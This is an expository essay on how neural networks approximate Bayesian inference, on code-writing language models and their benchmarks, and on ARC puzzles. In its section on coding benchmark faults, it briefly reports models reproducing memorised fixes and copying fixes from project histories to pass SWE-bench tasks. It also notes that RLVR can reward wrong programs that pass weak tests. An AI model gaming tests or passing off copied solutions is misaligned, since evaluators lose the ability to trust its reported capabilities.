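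In general, if q is the network's prediction for a label y at input x, given the data D, and p is the exact Bayesian prediction, then

average loss = E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[KL(p ‖ q)] + constant.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The constant doesn't depend on the network, so gradient descent on an ordinary prediction loss pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer. The designer only needs to be able to simulate tasks from the prior. The formula doesn't guarantee that training will reach the Bayesian answer.

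Müller and colleagues tested the network on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over smooth curves for which a computer can work out the exact answer. The network's predictions and error bars were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness of the curves was itself unknown, no exact formula existed, but the network predicted better than the two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than the quicker one. This comparison excludes training time, so training the network is worthwhile only if people use it on many datasets. On very small tables of real data, with 30 labelled rows each, the network ranked ahead of seven other methods on average and was the best calibrated. Its average calibration error was 2.5 percentage points, against 6.6 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

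The approximation gets worse as the problem gets more complicated. *Universal priors* (2026) used training priors with only two, five or ten components to make it possible to calculate the exact estimates, and the trained transformer stayed very close to them. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also found good agreement in a range of settings, but matching the Bayesian prediction became harder with more input dimensions and more components in the prior.

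A prior-data fitted network predicts labels without producing a posterior over hypotheses, so its predictions alone don't show a user which rule generated the data. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to output samples from the posterior for common statistical models. The samples were about as good as those from standard methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through the possible hypotheses and spends more time on the more probable ones. The hypotheses here are lists of numbers, such as regression coefficients. Posteriors over programs are much harder to learn, because a small change to a program can change its output completely.

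### TabPFN and the limits of a trained prior

The best-known system of this type is TabPFN, which predicts a missing column in a table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. To make a table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, sends random noise through it, and records the values at some of the points as columns. The connections between points can be small neural networks, decision trees or simple functions. The program also adds complications such as missing values so that the network learns to handle them. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

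The researchers tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the classification tasks, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods did after four hours of tuning. With default settings, TabPFN scored 0.939 and CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.752. These scores are rescaled so that the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes small differences in accuracy look large. CatBoost did better than TabPFN on some datasets.

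The result is remarkable because decision trees had dominated this kind of data for two decades, and TabPFN had never trained on a real table. It is also good evidence that gradient descent can learn approximate Bayesian inference, at least for predictions.

However, the evidence for the software's accuracy stopped at 10,000 rows, although it can fit tables of up to 50 million cells into memory. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models for antibody characterization* used a later version for some tasks but left it out of one with 813,878 training examples, because that was far beyond its intended size. With so much data, the prior matters less anyway, and conventional training has enough examples.

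TabPFN's answers are also Bayesian only with respect to the artificial tables it was trained on. If real tables of some kind rarely resemble those, the network can assign high probability to wrong answers. Its advantage over older methods may shrink on medical records, where *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no overall gain.

For sequence prediction, Li and Teng also bound the error under such a mismatch. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the bound is of order log C + Cη, where η is again the predictor's average shortfall. Even a tiny η can therefore add a lot to the bound when C is large.

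Their proof shows how a model can predict well on average and still fail on a particular source. If an opening string occurs once in a million training sequences, replacing the predictor's next 10,000 guesses after it with coin flips raises the average loss by at most 0.01 bits, too little for an ordinary test to detect. But the predictor is now useless for 10,000 steps on a source that always produces this opening and then continues in a fixed way. This is an argument for adding more examples of rare but important tasks to the training data.

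### Networks trained on random programs

The most ambitious prior for an amortised predictor is Solomonoff's prior over all programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* describes an attempt to train networks on it. The researchers wrote a seven-instruction variant of a deliberately minimal programming language, generated random programs in it, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. The networks trained on about 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols, learning to predict the next symbol.

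The first experiments tested whether networks can do this kind of inference at all, using a simpler source for which an exact answer exists. Each sequence came from a random tree that determines how many of the preceding bits affect the next one. The context tree weighting algorithm averages over all such trees efficiently to give the Bayesian prediction. The largest transformer matched this prediction, and the largest LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, came close. Larger networks did better in every design.

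However, the transformers failed when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256. An exact Bayesian predictor improves with more data, so this shows that the transformers had learned to reproduce the Bayesian answer within the range of their training but had not learned a general method of computing it. The LSTMs did much better on the longer sequences.

The evidence from random programs is weaker. Nobody can compute the true Solomonoff prediction, so the researchers compared the networks with a loose limit based on the length of each generating program, and all the networks beat it. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, which is consistent with the theory. Training on random programs also slightly improved the transformers' accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

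So the networks learned something general from random programs, but the experiment doesn't show that they approximate Solomonoff induction in any strong sense. The researchers say they cannot guarantee this. They also point out that random programs rarely do anything people care about. The training data could in principle include a chess program, but the chance is negligible. Text written by people is much closer to the tasks people want done.

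*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) extended the idea by training a transformer on the output of random computations to prepare it for real data. The transformer could predict sequences from several simple datasets before it had trained on any of them. Data generated this way might therefore supplement real data where they are scarce.

### How language models update their beliefs

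Language models train on text rather than samples from a known prior, so there is generally no exact posterior to compare their outputs with. Researchers therefore rely on narrow tests with known answers.

Saurav Kadavath and co-authors (2022) found that large language models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The loss function favours calibration because a model lowers its average loss by matching the real frequencies of the next token. Later training can worsen calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an average calibration error of 0.7 percentage points on a set of exam questions before the model was trained to be a helpful assistant, and 7.4 points afterwards. Katherine Tian and co-authors (2023) found that such assistants were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers than when researchers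 used the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

Good calibration on exam questions doesn't show that a model revises its probabilities correctly when new evidence arrives. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Ritwik Gupta and co-authors, 2025) tested this by showing models the results of tosses of a biased coin and measuring the probability they assigned to the next result. The models' initial predictions were biased, even when the prompt described the coin. As the results accumulated, the predictions moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the error came from the initial bias.

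Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes (2024) applied a stricter test. A Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after the next observation. If she now gives heads 60%, her average prediction after one more imagined toss must still be 60%. Otherwise, she could have known in advance which way her prediction would change. They had several language models continue sequences with their own predictions and found that the probabilities drifted, so the models were not strictly Bayesian. The two studies are compatible because a model can follow Bayes' rule approximately as evidence comes in and still fail a test of exact consistency.

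The gap is larger on more realistic tasks. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and co-authors had models recommend flights to a simulated customer with fixed but unknown preferences, such as for price and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the possible preferences chose correctly 81% of the time after the last round. Most language models hardly improved after the first round.

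The researchers then trained language models on the Bayesian program's choices, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. This worked better than training on the correct choices. One reason may be that the correct flight in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, so a model that imitates it learns partly from noise. The Bayesian program's guess depends only on the evidence so far. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and online shop products, although they had not been trained this way on either task.

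This is another example of amortised inference, with an explicit Bayesian program as the teacher. It shows that a language model can learn a usable updating procedure by gradient descent, and suggests that ordinary training on text had not already produced one, at least in the fairly small models that Qiu and co-authors trained.

### Choosing at random

A trained network is a fixed function with no randomness. A language model outputs a probability for every next token, and separate software uses a random-number generator to draw a token from those probabilities. To imitate a fair die, the network has to give the six faces equal probabilities.

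Many language models don't choose randomly when asked to. Yiming Zhang and co-authors (2024) asked Llama-2-13B-chat for a random number between one and ten, and it chose five far too often. Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg (2024) asked models for series of coin flips. GPT-4 and Llama 3 reproduced most of the biases that people show in the same task and often exaggerated them, while the older GPT-3.5 was more random.

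The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to be an important cause of poor random sampling. Peter West and Christopher Potts (2025) compared assistants with the same models before that training. The assistants were worse at producing random numbers, where they favoured seven, and at games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. This makes sense, because most of that training rewards a single good answer rather than variety.

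Jia Gu and co-authors (2024) found that models could often recognise and describe a probability distribution but could not draw samples that followed it. A model may therefore correctly state that each face of a fair die has a probability of one sixth but generate too many fours when simulating rolls.

The weakness doesn't seem to be fundamental. Zhang and co-authors trained models to spread their probabilities evenly on a few tasks, and the models also improved on new tasks. A model that can run code doesn't need this skill, since it can generate a much better random number with one line of Python. These tests also used models that developers have since replaced.

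### Writing a probabilistic program

Inference can also be left to separate software. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Lionel Wong and co-authors used a language model to translate English into a probabilistic program and a general-purpose inference engine to do the calculation. One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament in which players differ in strength and sometimes don't try hard.

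In a simpler version, each player is strong or weak with equal probability. A strong player always beats a weak one, and players of equal strength are equally likely to win. If Ann beats Ben, the probability that Ann is strong rises from 50% to 75%. If Ben then beats Cy, it rises to 83%, although Ann didn't play, because Ben's win makes it more likely that he is strong. The language model only has to write down the assumptions and the two results. The engine goes through the eight combinations of strong and weak players and adds up their probabilities.

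*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) divides the work in a similar way for the number game. Given the examples, a language model generates rules in plain English, such as "powers of two". A conventional calculation then weights them by their prior and by the size principle. This removes the need to list thousands of hypotheses in advance, but a rule that the language model never generates gets no weight, however well it fits the examples.

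In 2025, Wong and other researchers extended the approach to situations for which nobody had prepared a model. They gave people and machines short stories about sports contests, with unexpected details added, and asked for judgments such as who would win. In their system, a language model selected the relevant background facts and wrote a new probabilistic program for each story. The system's answers were closer to people's than those the same language model gave alone, with or without a chain of thought. Agreement with people is the right way to test a theory of human thinking, but it doesn't show that the answers were correct.

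Systems like these supply the posterior over structured hypotheses, and the engine also supplies any randomness the calculation needs. They don't show whether gradient descent can teach a network to do the inference itself. Calibration still depends on the language model, because even a perfect engine returns a precise but wrong probability if the program's assumptions are wrong. In the tug-of-war example, if strong players lose to weak ones a third of the time, Ben's win over Cy is much weaker evidence about Ann than it is in the program.

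## Language models that write code: benchmarks and use in industry

Training on an enormous amount of human-written source code gives a language model a strong prior over programs, so it does not have to find each one from scratch. During this training, gradient descent only has to improve the model's predictions of the next token in existing code, whereas in the tests by Gaunt and colleagues it had to find one particular program from a few examples. Next-token prediction also allows partial progress, which parity does not. A model can lower its loss a little by learning that a colon follows "else", and a little more by learning that a newly defined variable will probably appear again.

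The probability that a model writes a given program is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token. If a function has 20 tokens and the model assigns each correct token a probability of 80%, it writes the whole function about 1.2% of the time, or once in 87 attempts. Choosing the tokens at random from a vocabulary of only 100 would take about 10⁴⁰ attempts. The model's chance of writing a correct program is higher than 1.2%, because many different programs compute the same function.

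### From predicting code to working software

Pretraining on human code gives a model a prior over programs, but it teaches the model to write what usually comes next, which is not always correct. OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). The effect grew with the size of the model.

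Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards programs that pass unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the expected result. This favours working code over typical code, but it also rewards wrong programs that the tests fail to catch.

A trained model's weights normally stay fixed during use, but the system can sample several programs, run them and discard those that fail. Sampling helps only if the model gives a correct program a reasonable probability. The system can also try to repair a failed program by adding the error message to the model's input and asking for a new version. Coding agents do this in a loop, with the model reading files, editing them and running tests. Running a program adds information the model did not have about how that program behaves.

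### How much selection by tests adds

Chen and colleagues measured the benefits of selection and training separately. They trained GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on 159 GB of Python from GitHub. They wrote 164 new test problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones. The problems in this set, HumanEval, have English descriptions and an average of 7.7 unit tests each.

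With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 samples per problem, at least one Codex sample was correct for 72.3% of the problems (the paper's abstract gives 70.2%). The gain is largest on problems that the model solves only occasionally. In one published example, a single sample was correct with probability 0.005, so 100 independent samples would include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

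A version called Codex-S, which had further training on self-contained functions, shows how much depends on the method of choosing:

| Method of choosing the answer | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| One sample | 37.7% |
| Of 100 samples, the one with the highest average token probability | 44.5% |
| Of 100 samples, any that passes the tests | 77.5% |

The model's own probabilities are therefore a much weaker guide than running the code, but the last row uses the same tests to choose the answer and to grade it, which a user could not do. Programming contests allow a fairer comparison because each problem comes with three public examples and the judges keep other tests hidden. On introductory contest problems, one Codex sample passed the hidden tests 4.1% of the time. When Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples and kept only those that passed the three examples, a remaining sample passed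 the hidden tests 22.8% of the time. At least one of the 1,000 was correct for 25.0% of the problems, so filtering with three examples gave most of the possible gain.

Selecting among samples did not remove the model's weakness at combining operations. Chen and colleagues wrote task descriptions that chained together several of 13 simple string operations, such as converting text to lower case. Each added operation divided the pass rate by two or three, so a system that relies on sampling needs two or three times as many samples for each extra step.

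Later models improved quickly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists HumanEval scores of 47.0% with one sample and 92.1% with 100 samples for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. One-sample scores above 90% are now common, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between strong models.

### Programs from examples alone

Each HumanEval problem includes an English description of what the program should do. A model given only example inputs and outputs must also infer the task. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, found that pretrained language models were poor at writing programs from such examples, even though they could write code from descriptions.

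Further training helped a great deal. Li and Ellis started with a small set of programs, had a language model write many similar ones with suitable inputs, and ran each program on its inputs to get the outputs. They then trained a code model to predict each program from its inputs and outputs. This is amortised inference, with a language model supplying the prior. Their 33-billion-weight model chose a program that was right on every held-out case for 82% of a difficult set of text-editing tasks, compared with 33% for FlashFill in Excel. FlashFill's successor, FlashFill++, was still better at finding a correct program at all, doing so for about 100% of tasks, compared with 88% for Li and Ellis's model.

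The trained model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, which the system checked against the examples. That is a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so the model did better than random guessing. The computing time for a problem depended mostly on the probability the model gave to the right program after reading the examples. The program's length and prior probability were much poorer predictors.

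Accuracy fell on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A 7-billion-weight model solved 76% of the difficult text-editing tasks after training on programs for similar tasks, but 59% after training on a simpler collection. Li and Ellis trained a model on drawing programs of up to 12 lines and tested it on longer ones. When they added its own correct solutions to the training data and repeated the process, the number of longer problems it solved roughly tripled. It still failed on problems unlike any it could already solve, because its samples included no correct solutions to learn from. A model trained on similar problems could solve these problems, so the failure was not due to limited expressivity.

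Language models usually train on data that outsiders cannot inspect, which makes it hard to tell how unfamiliar a test really is. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch. They generated about 7 million arithmetic formulas with up to six operations and trained each model on a million of them. Given 1,000 inputs and outputs, the model had to write a matching formula. Some tests used formulas whose graphs had unfamiliar shapes, and others used formulas with unfamiliar structures:

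| What was unfamiliar | Familiar cases solved | Unfamiliar cases solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The formula's behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| The formula's structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The models could thus rearrange familiar pieces of code to produce new behaviour, but they had more trouble with new arrangements. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect harder problems, because the unfamiliar structures were also farther from the average formula. Accuracy rose with computing power, but each equal gain required multiplying the power by the same factor. These models had at most eight layers and wrote no chain of thought, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a large language model can do.

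Better search can also get more from the same prior. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) sampled programs from a language model and let the system request further examples. The system groups programs that behave alike on a set of test inputs, then picks the input whose output is expected to rule out the most programs. For example, doubling, squaring and adding two all turn 2 into 4. The input 3 would separate them, since they give 6, 9 and 5, but the input 0 would not separate doubling from squaring.

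They proved that few questions are enough when the prior is good. If the target's group has a prior probability of one in a thousand and every answer provides at least 0.7 bits of information, the system stops after at most 13 questions. It is certain to stop at the right group only if no wrong group has a higher prior probability than the target's group.

On CodeARC, a set of 1,114 hidden Python functions, the method was usually more accurate than letting the language model choose its own questions. With ten initial examples, Olmo3-7B improved from 11% to 33% and Qwen2.5-32B from 30% to 42%, but Ministral-8B fell from 26% to 23%. The main problem was overconfidence, as the group of programs to which a model assigned the highest probability was right far less often than that probability implied. Chan and Cotterell tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion weights, so stronger models may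 have better priors.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities

The drawing model improved by training on its own successes, which is also how RLVR works. Researchers disagree about whether such training can give a model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the model's sampled answers was correct. The RLVR models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 samples each, the share that a 32-billion-weight model solved was about 9 percentage points higher before RLVR than after.

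For example, a hypothetical model might solve problem A in 30% of samples and problem B in 2% before RLVR, then A in 90% and B in none afterwards. Its average success rate with one sample rises from 16% to 45%. With 100 samples, the original model almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, while the new model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend that range. Lucky guesses can inflate mathematics scores when a model is sampled many times, so they checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one valid derivation for most of them. Guessing is a smaller concern for code because a program must pass every test.

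Their code experiments, though, started from models that had already been trained beyond pretraining. One had been trained to follow instructions, and the other had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through RLVR. The experiments compare each model before and after one further round of RLVR, and some of the abilities the distilled model had beforehand may have come from its teacher's RLVR.

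Critics reply that improving small skills can create a new large one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR strengthens simple steps that a model can already do, which lets it produce long solutions that were absent before. If a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, the whole solution is right about once in 4.5 million attempts. The original model could in principle produce that solution, but nobody would find it by sampling. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% makes the whole solution right 21% of the time.

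*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports such an effect in models that handle images and text. After RLVR, the models solved artificial spatial tasks that the original models had failed at every sample count tested, and improved on realistic maps. On language tasks, however, RLVR may mainly improve efficiency, according to the same paper. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on the model's starting point. RLVR sharpens what the model already does well and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

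This seems the most reasonable reading, since most of the disagreement is about how rare successes must be before a model counts as lacking an ability. It also fits the theory that RLVR needs some successes to reward. For code, if good tests are available, a system can check hundreds of samples and use the original model's wider range, but the RLVR model is better for someone who wants one reliable answer. Yue and colleagues studied the open models of early 2025 and did not settle whether much longer training would change the result.

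### Evolving programs

A language model can also propose changes to a program over many rounds. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with an evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it improves a population of programs. In each round, a language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, runs and scores each version. The next round builds on the best versions.

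One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice reduces the 4 × 4 case to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can verify it without trusting the language model, by expanding the formulas and checking that they give the right product.

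Alexander Novikov and co-authors, who built AlphaEvolve, started it with a program that used gradient descent to search for numerical formulas. The language model rewrote this program to search better, and the rewritten program found these formulas. Gradient descent thus both trained the language model and fitted the numbers in the formulas, while the evolutionary search chose the structure of the fitting program. Sheneman's combination of a language model and gradient descent divides the work in much the same way.

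Such a search needs a fast and trustworthy score. The user must also supply a description of the problem and a first program, usually a simple one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that subject experts spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. The approach does not seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, although the two systems had different computing budgets.

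### Faults in coding benchmarks

HumanEval tests models on writing single functions, but most programming involves changing a large existing project. SWE-bench tests this with real bugs from public Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed. Hidden tests check that the model's change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers select 500 of the better problems. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure.

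OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. Others checked for features missing from the description. These flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

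Memorisation, by contrast, inflated the scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes, and Gemini needed only a problem's ID to do so. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one of them, it mentioned an option from a later release of the software, which the tests required but the problem description did not.

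OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, then retracted the recommendation after auditing it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that incomplete repairs could pass.

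If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the sound ones. Its code may have happened to meet an unstated requirement, reproduced a memorized fix or passed weak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' own histories.

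OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its models, but independent work supports its finding. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes a separate audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Exact scores near the top of either benchmark therefore mean little. The overall rise in scores is still good evidence of large progress, because neither memorization nor weak tests could plausibly account for most of an increase from 23% to 80%.

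### Evidence from use

Companies report that language models write a large share of their code. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) attributes more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 to its own model, Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell these systems, and outsiders cannot check their figures. The figures can also overstate how much of the work the models do, because a line that the programmer was about to type counts in full even if the model's completion saved only a few seconds.

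Language models are especially well suited to translating existing software, because the old program already defines what the new one should do and its tests can check each part. A prominent example is Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. A successful port is good evidence that a system can produce a large working program, but weaker evidence that it can decide what a new program should do.

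Studies of many projects find smaller and more mixed effects. Hao He and co-authors (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Development sped up substantially, but only for a short time. Code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic checkers rose and stayed higher, which the researchers found contributed to the later slowdown. Developers chose whether to adopt Cursor, so the comparison depends on how well the matching accounts for other differences between the projects.

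According to MIT Sloan's summary (September 2026) of work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Counts of code therefore overstate the gain to users. Review, testing and decisions about what to build may limit the number of releases, or AI may lead people to make more changes of less value.

### METR's time horizons

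METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. It estimates a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, can differ greatly. In METR's first report, in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. On a curve through those points, the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, which gives about a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task. The 80% horizon is the better guide when results are hard to check.

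METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably. That month, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. These figures are for self-contained tasks with a clear way to score the result. Ordinary work often depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a colleague for 16 hours.

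A time horizon measures a model together with the agent software that lets it run code and correct its mistakes. SWE-bench scores and the code that companies merge also depend on both, and merged code depends on human reviewers as well. None of these results can show what SGD achieves alone, because human programmers wrote the training data and the system got information from tests while it worked on each new program. The improvement from one model to the next doesn't isolate SGD's contribution either, because developers usually change the data, the rewards and the agent software together.

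An experiment on SGD alone would use known training data and sample one program per problem, without running or repairing it. The one-sample results of Voigt and colleagues come close to this, but only cover small models and short formulas. Outside researchers cannot run the experiment on the strongest models because they do not know which programs those models were trained on.

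## ARC puzzles: inferring a new rule from a few examples

Testers who cannot inspect a model's training data can still write new problems and keep them secret. François Chollet did this in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle has its own rule. The solver typically gets about three input grids with their correct outputs and has to produce the output for another input. Grids can be up to 30 × 30, in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Random guessing will almost never work, since even a 3 × 3 grid has a billion possible colourings.

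Here is a small puzzle of this kind. Each digit stands for a colour, 0 is black, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 3 0 0 / 3 0 4 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 / 3 0 4 |
| Test | 8 0 1 / 0 0 0 / 6 0 0 | ? |

Both examples fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or land on another coloured cell. The second example would also fit a simpler rule, that every coloured cell moves down one row, but in the first example the 2 moves down two rows and the 5 stays where it is. In the test grid, the 8 lands on the 6 and the 1 falls to the bottom, which gives 0 0 0 / 8 0 0 / 6 0 1.

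Another rule, "sort each column with the smallest number at the top", also fits both examples, but it puts the 8 below the 6. Hardly anyone would think of it, because people see coloured blocks and know that things fall. A language model usually receives the digits as text, so it may be just as likely to infer sorting as falling. As in Tenenbaum's number game, the examples determine the answer only for a solver with a suitable prior.

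### Why the rules have to be new

Chollet explained ARC's design in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. ARC therefore relies only on knowledge that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and uses a different rule for each puzzle.

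Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares the idea to setting an exam, where only new questions can distinguish a student who understands the subject from one who has memorised past papers. The book also makes the strong claim that trained networks cannot build new programs by themselves at test time, and that a language model cannot solve a problem that has no direct equivalent in its training data.

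ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has run yearly competitions on the puzzles since 2024. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that often combine several rules, and ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games. Each version has public examples for practice and hidden ones for scoring. Competition entries run offline on a fully private set. Commercial models run on their companies' servers, so ARC Prize tests them on a "semi-private" set, which the companies could in principle see.

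### Writing the rule or predicting the grid

One way to solve a puzzle is induction, in which the system writes a program. For the falling blocks, the program could move the coloured cells to the bottom of each column, keeping their order, and fill the space above them with black. If the program reproduces both example outputs, the system runs it on the test input. The other way is transduction, in which a network takes the examples and the test input and predicts the output grid without stating a rule.

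Checking programs against the examples rules out most wrong ones, though not the sorting rule. Transduction lacks this check but can work for rules that are hard to write as code, such as "remove the specks that look like noise".

Wen-Ding Li and co-authors (2024) compared the two approaches in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, which won ARC Prize's first paper award that year. They wrote Python solutions to about a hundred of the public training puzzles, along with code to generate new input grids. Language models then recombined these programs into hundreds of thousands of new puzzles. The researchers trained two copies of a language model with 8 billion weights on these puzzles, one to write the program and one to predict the grid.

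The two networks solved different puzzles. The program writer was better at exact calculation, such as counting, and at combining several ideas, while the grid predictor was better at fuzzier perceptual rules. The combined system used a program if it found one that reproduced the examples, and otherwise used the direct prediction. It solved almost 57% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, close to the average person's score of about 60%.

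The two networks had the same architecture and training puzzles, so the difference in their results must come from what they had to output. The network that writes programs only has to specify the operations, because Python executes them. The network that predicts grids has to carry out the operations itself, but it never has to define "noise" in code. A single score on these puzzles therefore depends on at least two abilities.

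### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training improves transduction by changing the network's weights separately for each puzzle. Ekin Akyürek and co-authors (2024) turned a puzzle's own examples into practice problems. If a puzzle has three examples, they train the network to predict each one's output from its input and the other two examples. Rotations and reflections turn these three problems into 24, and swapping colours produces many more. All the grids in a practice problem must get the same rotation, because a quarter turn can change the rule, for example from "objects fall" to "objects slide sideways".

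After training briefly on these problems by gradient descent, the network predicts the output for several transformed versions of the real test puzzle, reverses each transformation and chooses an answer by vote. An 8-billion-weight model solved 53% of the public evaluation puzzles this way, and 61.9% when combined with systems that write programs.

A few gradient steps seem better at adapting a procedure the network nearly has than at building one it lacks. Macfarlane and colleagues tried test-time training on short symbol sequences. A transformer with test-time training solved none of the longer shifts and 14% of the new combinations of operations, about the same as an identical transformer without it. Those networks were small and had trained on few kinds of task, so they had less to adapt.

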